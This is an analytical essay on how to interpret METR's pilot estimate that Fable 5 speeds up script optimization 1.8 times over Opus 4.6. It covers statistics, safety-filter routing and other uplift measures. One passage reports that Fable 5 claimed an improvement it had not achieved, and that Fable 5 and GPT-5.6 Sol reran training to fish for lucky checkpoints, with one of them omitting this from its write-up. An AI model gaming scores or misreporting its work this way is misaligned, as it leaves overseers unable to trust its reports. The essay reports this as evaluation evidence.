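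A flat curve also makes the speed-up estimate sensitive to small errors. If the Fable 5 group's average runtime falls from 20.5 minutes after three hours to 20 minutes after five, an error of half a minute in the reference performance changes the speed-up from 1.6 to 2.7. Comparing final scores has the opposite problem near a ceiling, because both groups end up with almost the same script and the better model seems to add nothing.

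*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 recommendations for studies like METR's, advises researchers to look for ceilings in a pilot before running the main experiment. A fine-tuning script usually leaves room for small further gains, but they may be too small to separate two groups.

Averaging scores has the advantage over averaging finishing times that it includes everybody. Some participants may never reach the reference performance, and leaving them out of an average finishing time makes their group look faster than it is. METR's time horizons have this weakness, since they rely on the average time of successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, when scores are averaged,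 the 4.4 hours are the time at which a group's average passes a certain level, and perhaps no single participant reached that level at 4.4 hours.

### Why a few participants give a wide interval

METR reports the 1.8-times speed-up with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The width of the range depends mostly on how many participants there were and how much they differ.

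Speed-ups multiply, so it is easier to work with the logarithms of people's times. Suppose these logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a typical person with Opus 4.6 needs eight hours to reach some score, about two-thirds of people using that model would need between 4.9 and 13.2 hours. A fairly quick person with Opus 4.6 would finish almost as soon as a typical person with Fable 5.

The ends of the interval are the measured speed-up divided and multiplied by exp(1.96 × s × √(2/n)), where n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation. With five people per group and s = 0.5, this factor is 1.86, so the interval around 1.8 runs from roughly 1.0 to 3.4. With twenty people per group, the factor falls to 1.36 and the interval narrows to 1.3 to 2.5. The formula makes the interval slightly too narrow for very small groups. The usual correction for only ten people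 in total replaces 1.96 with 2.31, which widens the first interval to 0.9 to 3.8.

The standard deviation of 0.5 is invented, and the real one could be larger. ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times behind them were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. That factor corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.83. Those people worked on many kinds of task, so the pilot's participants, who all worked on the same one, may have been more alike.

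| People per group | Range if s = 0.5 | Range if s = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 0.6 to 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 to 2.5 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| 80 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 2.4 |

The lower end of METR's interval matters most. If it is above 1, luck alone is unlikely to explain the Fable 5 group's lead. If it is below 1, the pilot is compatible with no advantage, although 1.8 remains the best single estimate. Dividing the upper end by the lower end gives a rough idea of precision. In the invented cases with s = 0.5, this ratio is about 3.5 for groups of five and 1.9 for groups of twenty. With a ratio near 3.5, the pilot could not reliably distinguish a speed-up of 1.8 times from one of, say, 1.4 times.

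Calculating the interval for t* is harder than the simple formula makes it look, because both curves are uncertain. A common method is to draw new groups at random from the actual participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculate the speed-up. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In some draws the Fable 5 group may not reach the reference performance within eight hours, and those draws show only that the speed-up is below 1. The method is also unreliable for very small groups, because every draw reuses the same few people.

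### How many people would be enough

*Principles and Guidelines* asks that new claims about AI have a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the treatment had no effect.) When researchers have no earlier studies to go by, it recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, a study would need nearly 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at that threshold. Paying both groups for eight hours per person, at the $150 an hour METR paid in 2025, would cost about $400,000.

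The pilot would need far fewer participants if its result is about right. If s is 0.5, a 1.8-times speed-up equals 1.2 standard deviations, and about 20 people per group would be enough. If s is 0.83, the pilot would need more than 50 per group. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000.

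Small studies also tend to overestimate effects, because a result from small groups usually looks impressive only if luck has enlarged it, and researchers are more likely to publish and discuss impressive results. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that repeat studies typically find less than half the original effect. Halving a 1.8-times speed-up on a logarithmic scale gives a speed-up of about 1.35 times. That is probably too large a discount for METR, which doesn't seem to hold back disappointing results. It published an unexpected slowdown in 2025 and a set of inconclusive estimates in February.

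### Differences between the two groups of people

Random assignment can still put a better engineer in one group by chance. Suppose each group has five people, and one person in the Fable 5 group is an expert who takes a third of the usual time with either model. That expert would cut the group's typical time by about 20%, so a true speed-up of 1.5 would look like 1.8.

The confidence interval allows for such luck, but researchers can also reduce the luck itself. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring people's skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups. Researchers can then sort participants into levels and randomise within each level, so that both groups get a similar number of experts. They can also give everyone a short test first and adjust the final result for it. If the test correlates at 0.7 with the final result, the adjustment removes about half of the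 variation between people, which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants.

Skill with AI is separate from skill with training code. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a novice might get little from an AI model but succeed with the same model after six months learning to use it. In METR's pilot, participants may also have known one model better than the other. People who had spent months with Opus 4.6 may have kept habits that suited the older model, such as splitting work into small steps and checking each one. That would make Fable 5 look less useful than it becomes with practice.

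The practitioners suggested screening participants for AI skill, giving them introductory training, or correcting for their skill afterwards. The best choice depends on the question. One interviewee distinguished how well people use a model now from how well they would use it after a few years of getting better at working with AI. A company deciding what to buy this month needs to know the first, while someone forecasting AI progress needs something closer to the second.

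If participants recognised their model, their expectations may also have changed how hard they tried. Paskov and colleagues point out that this isn't always an error, since people outside experiments also know which model they are using. But it would then be an error to attribute the whole 1.8-times speed-up to the model's abilities.

The score is a measured time, so opinions of Fable 5 can't influence it directly, but people still have to judge whether a faster script is valid and analyse the data. *Principles and Guidelines* advises keeping these people unaware of who used which model, and asks researchers to report which roles they managed to blind. It also recommends giving both groups the same interface. If Fable 5 came with a better coding tool, the speed-up would be partly due to the tool.

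### When Fable 5 hands the work to Opus 4.8

People who got Fable 5 may not have worked with it the whole time, because of its filters. When Fable 5 came back in July after the export ban, many users thought it had become less capable. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group found the reason within a day. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 without users noticing, and Anthropic had not changed Fable 5 itself.

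Fable 5's filters could plausibly have misfired in METR's pilot, even though speeding up a training script has nothing to do with hacking. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Optimising a training script also takes a lot of command-line work.

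Suppose Fable 5 halves the time work takes compared with Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.8 makes it only 1.3 times as fast. If a job takes eight hours with Opus 4.6 and the filters pass a fifth of it to Opus 4.8, that part takes 1.2 hours and the rest takes 3.2, for a total of 4.4 hours. The measured speed-up would then be 1.8, even though Fable 5 without interruptions would have given 2.

Both figures would be correct. The 1.8 would measure the speed-up people get from Fable 5 as Anthropic sells it, and the 2 would measure the speed-up from the model without its filters, which is closer to what a researcher inside Anthropic might have. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends making the first comparison the main result and counting every participant in the group they were assigned to. Researchers can then estimate the speed-up without filters from logs of which model answered each request. Removing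 everyone whose requests triggered the filter would undo the randomisation, because these people may have been attempting the hardest improvements.

Safeguards can also change during an experiment. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the interviewee's team was still designing its study, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. In a comparison of two models, a change like this affects only one group, so that group's average would mix results from two versions of the model. The practitioners interviewed wanted AI companies to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. Without that guarantee, running both groups over the same few days limits the effect of such a change.

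### What active human time leaves out

Active human time excludes the hours agents work unattended, the tokens they process, and the GPU time for test runs, so a better model can save human hours without saving money.

For example, suppose eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, and the Opus 4.6 run adds $50 in model fees and $100 in GPU time, for a total of $1,350. With Fable 5, the researcher spends 4.4 hours, which cost $660. If model fees rise to $400 and GPU time to $290, the total is still $1,350, though the researcher has 3.6 hours free for other work.

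GPU time can also explain part of the speed-up. A model that launches twenty test runs at once will find a fast setting sooner than one that launches two, even if its ideas are no better. Only a team with plenty of spare GPUs would get this benefit. METR could separate the effect of better ideas from that of more GPU time by giving both groups the same GPU budget, or by plotting scores against total cost as well as hours.

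*Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring the hours with software that logs active time, idle time and the number of requests to the AI. But the log doesn't show whether someone looking at a still screen is thinking about the script or something unrelated.

### Deciding what to measure in advance

Researchers calculating a speed-up must choose whether to set the reference point at four hours or eight, whether to average runtimes or their logarithms, and whether to keep a participant whose script broke. If they choose after seeing the data, they may unintentionally pick the version with the largest effect. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends registering one main outcome before the experiment starts and reporting any later change. For METR's pilot, eight hours is at least the natural reference point, since the participants' time ended then.

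*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a standard form for stating a result, which names the people, task, comparison, period and uncertainty. In that form, METR's finding, given with its confidence interval, is that in an eight-hour study, assignment to Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 cut the active time its participants needed to reach a given performance on one fine-tuning script by about 45%. The pilot supports this statement, but not the broader claim that "Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as fast".

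Following all 33 recommendations would be a lot for a pilot study, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are more accurate.

### Would a second trial agree?

Even a perfectly run study has a source of uncertainty that its confidence interval leaves out. Another team would recruit different people, write different instructions and set up the models in another way, and each of these could change the true effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on LessWrong, estimates how much this matters for METR's 2025 trial, which had found a 19% slowdown. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* divides the measured effect into three parts:

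measured effect = average effect across studies + this study's own deviation + chance error

Using an ordinary confidence interval amounts to assuming that the deviation is zero, because the interval covers only chance error. A single study can't show how much studies differ, so the reanalysis takes that information from 276 collections of medical trials and six of economic trials. On a log scale, the typical deviation between studies of the same question was 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics.

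The best estimate of the average effect stayed at a slowdown of 10% to 20%, but it became much less certain. METR's own interval had run from 2% to 39% more time with AI. Allowing for differences between studies widened the plausible range to between 55% less time and 193% more. The probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

The borrowed information is the weak point, because trials of medicines may be a poor guide to trials of AI and the economic estimate rests on only 33 studies. The reanalysis suggests that AI studies may differ from one another even more than the medical and economic studies do, because AI helps with some tasks and takes over others completely. But two versions of METR's pilot that used the same script might differ less than two studies comparing AI with no AI, since everyone would work on the same problem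 with similar tools.

Variation between studies would also widen the pilot's interval. In the invented case with 20 people per group and s = 0.5, the interval was 1.3 to 2.5. Adding the medical level of variation widens it to about 1.1 to 3.1, and adding the economic level widens it to 0.9 to 3.6. Even with thousands of participants in the same experiment, the medical level of variation would leave a range of 1.2 to 2.8, and narrowing it further would require other teams to repeat the experiment.

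## Would the same speed-up appear in other research work?

The speed-up of 1.8 describes work on one fine-tuning script, and repeating the experiment would not show whether it holds for other research work. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.6 probably carries over best to other engineering tasks with a quick, measurable result. There is much less reason to expect a speed-up of 1.8 when researchers decide what to study, design experiments or interpret results. If only part of a project gets faster, the whole project speeds up by less than that part does.

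### Why the result might carry over

The task is to make training code faster, which AI researchers do in their own work and benefit from. It fills a working day, so participants have to plan, recover from failed attempts and decide when to drop an approach, which a 20-minute exercise wouldn't require. The score is a measured time, so it doesn't depend on how much people think AI helped them, which the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged badly.

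Like the study's task, fixing a training run that keeps crashing or reproducing another team's result requires researchers to find problems in unfamiliar code and test their changes. If Fable 5 helps more than Opus 4.6 with these steps, people should notice the difference in most projects with a lot of code.

Current models can also handle engineering that is messier than the pilot's task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two whole research projects to carry out alone. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

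Still, the speed-up would vary between engineering tasks. Fable 5 can save a person only a few minutes on a job that Opus 4.6 already gets right on the first attempt, but the speed-up could be far more than 1.8 on a job that Opus 4.6 can't do at all.

### Why a speed task suits AI agents

Measuring runtime gives quick and exact feedback. If a test run takes ten minutes, an agent can try 48 changes one after another in eight hours and see after each one whether the script got faster. By contrast, researchers can spend months on a badly chosen question and may still not know whether the question was poor or they just handled it badly.

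The 1.8 speed-up could be near the high end for research work, because AI companies can train their models on tasks that are easy to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

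METR makes a similar distinction when it tests models. It judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up mainly from a speed task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, a model of the same class as Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The pilot's participants never had to make decisions of this kind. METR's finding is one observation on one task, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

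### When the task needs a new idea

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also has a numerical score, but a good result requires a new research idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did on it. Each model had to invent a post-training method (a way of training a model further after its long first round) that beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

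Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper. By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, that share fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

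Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data did better but still didn't match the original result. Evidently, the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

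The pilot and InnovationEval both gave AI a number to improve, so a clear score alone can't make a task easy for AI. Engineers already know techniques that often speed up a slow script, and a short test shows whether they worked. InnovationEval required something new, and its scores were so noisy that a lucky result could look like progress.

Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage. Kirgis and colleagues say they couldn't test it because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits affected InnovationEval, they could also slow down people who use Fable 5 for similar work.

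### When there is no score at all

Kirgis and colleagues instead asked human experts to judge the work. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

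For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and open web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

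Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts.

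Epoch AI found a smaller shortfall when it tested models on its staff's regular work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

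Models are improving at this kind of work, but the improvement is hard to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of METR's November update on AI capabilities. One of METR's tasks was to design a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

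### People can supply the missing judgement

In these tests, AI worked largely alone, while the pilot measured people working with AI. An agent can save its user weeks of engineering even if the paper it writes by itself is rejected. A person might also have prevented some of the failures with little effort. For example, a researcher who read the personas agent's plan could have told it to find better data and test its other ideas before settling on one.

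But people also have to check what the AI produces. Owen and Bye concluded from the inflated write-ups that someone would need to check all of the AI's research carefully. Suppose an analysis with Opus 4.6 takes six hours of engineering and four hours of checking and interpreting. If Fable 5 cuts the engineering to two hours but its more complicated work adds an hour of checking, the total falls from ten hours to seven. The whole analysis is then only about 1.4 times as fast, even though the engineering is three times as fast.

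None of these experiments compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so they can't show how much faster open-ended research would go with one than with the other. Even if both models failed when working alone, one could be much more useful to a person than the other.

### How the rest of a project dilutes the gain

Suppose a project takes 100 hours with Opus 4.6. The researcher spends 40 hours speeding up scripts and 60 hours designing experiments and interpreting them. If Fable 5 makes the script work 1.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes:

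60 + 40/1.8 = 82 hours

The project is therefore about 1.2 times as fast (100/82). Even if a model did all the script work instantly, the other 60 hours would remain, so the project could be at most 1.67 times as fast.

The result depends heavily on the 40% figure, which is invented. The same 1.8-fold speed-up would make the project only 1.05 times as fast if script work took up 10% of it, and 1.45 times as fast at 70%. The pilot's exact task probably takes up a small share of most projects. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks, in six categories, that contribute to research at a leading AI company, and speeding up a fine-tuning script covers very little of that list. To get near 40%, we have to assume that the 1.8-fold speed-up also applies to a lot of other engineering.

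### What changes when people reorganise their work

The calculation also assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, people do more of the tasks that have become faster. A researcher who used to spend two days deciding which of three approaches to test might now test all three, replacing some of the deliberation with engineering.

METR's May analysis of task substitution explains how this affects the measurement of uplift. It compares work with AI to work without it, but the same reasoning applies to two models. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the exact definitions:

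uplift on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

t is the number of hours a task takes, x is how many times someone does it, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. Each formula divides the hours a list of tasks takes before the change by the hours the same list takes after it. The formulas differ only in whether the list contains the old tasks, which people used to do, or the new tasks, which they choose now.

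In the 100-hour project, suppose the researcher speeds up five scripts at 8 hours each and runs five experiments that need 12 hours of thought each. With Fable 5, speeding up a script takes 4.4 hours. If the researcher still spends 40 hours on scripts and 60 on experiments, they can speed up nine scripts.

| Work | Hours with Opus 4.6 | Hours with Fable 5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: 5 scripts, 5 experiments | 100 | 82 | 1.22 |
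| New tasks: 9 scripts, 5 experiments | 132 | 100 | 1.32 |

Under some assumptions, the uplift in value (how much more the work is worth) is between 22% and 32%. With Fable 5, the researcher could do the old work in 82 hours instead of 100 and use the other 18 to do more of everything, for a gain of 22%. If they choose a different mix of tasks, it should be worth at least as much. With Opus 4.6, they could have done 76% of the new work in 100 hours, but they chose the old mix, so the new work is worth at most 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as much as the old.

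This reasoning holds only if doing 22% more of everything is worth 22% more, and if people know how much the AI speeds up each task and choose their work accordingly. METR warns that the order of the three figures could reverse if people don't.

A study with one fixed task measures uplift on old tasks, but for only one such task. The pilot's figure of 1.8 is higher than both figures in the table because it excludes the 60 hours of work that didn't get faster.

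The gap between the measures grows when AI greatly reduces the time a task takes. In one of METR's examples, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, but AI cuts the code change to one. Uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones. Under METR's assumption about how the two kinds of work combine, uplift in value is 124%.

### How much reorganising can add

Kwa's July note includes a standard economic formula for estimating the gain from reorganising. He applies it to coding and other research work, but it also works for the invented project:

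project speed-up = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of time that the faster work used to take, and g is how much faster it has become. σ describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is 0, neither can replace the other, and the formula gives the bottleneck calculation above. If σ is 1, people keep dividing their hours as before and simply get more of the faster work done, and the formula becomes g^β. If σ is 2, they move hours into the faster work, which in the invented project would grow from 40% to 55% of their time.

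| Speed-up on 40% of the work | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| 5 times | 1.47 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| 10 times | 1.56 | 2.51 | 4.60 |

Reorganising adds little with a 1.8-times speed-up, so the invented project still gains only 20% to 30%. It matters far more with a ten-times speed-up, where the project could become 1.6 to 4.6 times as fast. People who expect AI to speed up research dramatically can therefore answer the bottleneck argument much better for future models than for Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

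Kwa offers some evidence that σ isn't close to 0. If researchers spend half their time coding and the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck, AI can at most double their output of useful code. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the amount of code produced. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, which would give the invented project a speed-up of 1.24. But he points out that AI may write longer code for the same job, and that researchers may produce code that adds little to their research.

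METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Claude saved him an enormous amount of time per app, but he had hardly built any before, which suggests that he didn't value them much. In Kwa's example, people at METR have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

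METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its May survey of AI users because finishing tasks faster doesn't always produce more value. A researcher could easily confuse the two when working on training scripts. If they spend the 18 hours that Fable 5 saves on optimizing four more scripts that nobody will run again, they'll finish each one 1.8 times as fast, but the project will gain nothing.

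## How does the result compare with other measurements of uplift?

Several other estimates of how much AI helps researchers are also near 2, but none compares the same things as the pilot study's 1.8. Most compare work with AI to work without it. METR's study of Anthropic compares the pace of the whole company's progress in two periods, and that pace also depends on computing power and on how the company trains its models.

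### Multiplying two speed-ups

Multiplying METR's 1.8 by another study's speed-up for Opus 4.6 over no AI relies on a cancellation:

hours without AI / hours with Fable 5 = (hours without AI / hours with Opus 4.6) × (hours with Opus 4.6 / hours with Fable 5)

The hours with Opus 4.6 cancel only if they are the same in both fractions, so both studies need similar people, the same task and the same reference performance.

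For example, people without AI might need four hours to make a script run twice as fast, and people with Opus 4.6 might need two hours. The speed-up from Opus 4.6 is then 2, and multiplying it by 1.8 gives 3.6 for Fable 5. But the pilot's reference performance is what people reached after eight hours with Opus 4.6, probably a much faster script. If people without AI would need 40 hours to get that far, the speed-up from Fable 5 at that level is about 9, not 3.6.

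No published study comparing work with and without AI uses the pilot's script and reference performance, so there is not yet a result that can be multiplied by the pilot's 1.8 to estimate uplift over working without AI.

### What people say about their own work

The largest of these comparisons by number of people is a survey METR ran between February and April 2026. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was 3 times.

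METR asked about value in three ways: how long people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR expected the answers to the first and third questions to match, since someone who needs two months instead of one produces half as much per month. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find such questions hard.

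Task substitution could explain why speed came out higher than value, but both figures are self-reported, and METR has reasons to distrust them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. Self-reports had also been badly wrong in METR's 2025 trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could see public results of the AI-assisted work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

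METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to discount their impressions, or they may discount them too much. AI may also be less useful for their work. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

The survey also provides a rough comparison between newer and older AI. Looking back, the median respondent put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025, against 2 times in March 2026, which implies a gain of about 1.5 times in a year. METR's pilot found a gain of 1.8 times between models released four months apart. The faster rise is unsurprising because the pilot covers one task that suits AI agents, while the survey covers everything people do at work. The survey also closed before Fable 5 came out.

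Surveys inside Anthropic have given higher numbers. According to Kwa, the median employee reported 4 times as much output in March 2026. METR suspects that respondents think of the tasks they do now, including many they would never have done by hand.

Small samples are another problem. Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

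### What records of the work can show

Estimates based on records don't rely on people's memory. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether transcripts could replace experiments for estimating uplift. Deng presented the method as giving an upper bound on uplift.

A researcher might spend an hour getting an agent to build an interactive chart that would take 20 hours by hand, an apparent saving of 19 hours. Without AI, the researcher would probably have spent ten minutes on a simple graph. If that graph would have served just as well, using the agent took 50 minutes longer. A transcript records what the agent built but not what the researcher would have done without it.

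Epoch AI ran into the same limit when it studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change the contributors added to the shared code. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day without AI, so AI must have changed what these people produced. Epoch AI still treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or different software.

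An upper bound is most useful when it is low, because a high one is consistent with both large and small speedups. If records showed that AI saved people at most a tenth of their time, it could not have doubled their speed.

### Timing people with and without an agent

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to METR's pilot. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI agent as they tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers in machine learning and social science by running the original code. The agent cut the average time by slightly more than half.

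The true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, because sessions were limited to three hours. A fifth of the sessions without AI reached the limit before the person had finished, while everyone with an agent finished in time. For example, if five people would need 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 6 hours without AI, their average is 2.6 hours, but stopping the last person at three hours lowers it to 2. If people with an agent take one hour on average, the measured speed-up is then 2 times instead of 2.6.

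The researchers chose the papers, so participants couldn't hold tasks back the way developers did in METR's follow-up trial. But reproducing a paper is more routine than most research, because somebody has already chosen the question and written the code, and the target result is known. The experiment is also small. Its speed-up of about 2 is for working with an agent rather than without one, so its similarity to METR's 1.8 is a coincidence.

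Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents working alone on 39 similar reproduction tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 82% to 100% of them, depending on the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). When an agent can nearly always do the task alone, the person mostly sets it up and checks its work, so much of the time they still spend may depend on how carefully they check.

Scaffold choice mattered even more for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 95% with one scaffold and 51% with another. A difference that large could easily hide a difference between two models or be mistaken for one. The pilot's figure of 1.8 therefore applies to Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 with the tools participants had.

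### Kwa's argument from eight times as much code

Kwa's July note estimates uplift from a company's output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 times, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

The simplest version of the argument treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments:

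research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. He assumes that AI does nothing for the other work. In this model, researchers also keep dividing their time in the same way, so they produce as much of the other work as before. Code is then the only thing that changes, and it rises eightfold:

researcher uplift = 8^β = √8 = 2.83

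Researchers might not keep the same division of time, so Kwa repeats the calculation with the more general formula for reorganising a project, where σ is how easily code and other work can replace each other. He doesn't know how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, but he can work it out from the rise in output. Output rises by the speed-up per hour multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. If M is the rise in output, g the speed-up per hour and U the researcher uplift, and researchers choose their hours well, then:

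M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 and combining this with the earlier formula gives both g and U for any value of σ.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so merging eight times as much code requires a very large speed-up per hour of coding. A smaller speed-up is enough if code replaces other work easily, because researchers then spend nearly all day coding.

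This stability is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate vanishes when code output has risen by e², or about 7.4 times, and Anthropic's figure is 8. Moving σ from 1 to 1.5 therefore raises the uplift by only about 1%. If output had risen 20 times, the same move would raise the uplift by about 17%, so the argument will weaken if Anthropic's output keeps growing.

The estimate depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The simple formula gives exactly 2 if β is a third and 1.7 if it is a quarter. Kwa says he is very unsure of β and uses one half throughout for simplicity.

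Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who could be compared wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished change when they could use AI. If the true figure at Anthropic is 1.83, real output rose only 4.4-fold. With this correction, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 from a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Without it, the same version gives 2.33 to 2.66.

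Nate Rush combines two such corrections in his objection. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has little value, Anthropic's staff produce closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6.

Kwa answers the point about wordiness with figures from earlier quarters. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, then 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later rise should be real. AI probably also helps with other work. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

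These quarterly figures allow a comparison between generations of models. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in late 2025, and by spring they had models of the same class as Fable 5. Output per person rose by a factor of 3.2 (8/2.5) between the two periods. The square root of 3.2 is about 1.8, the same as METR's result.

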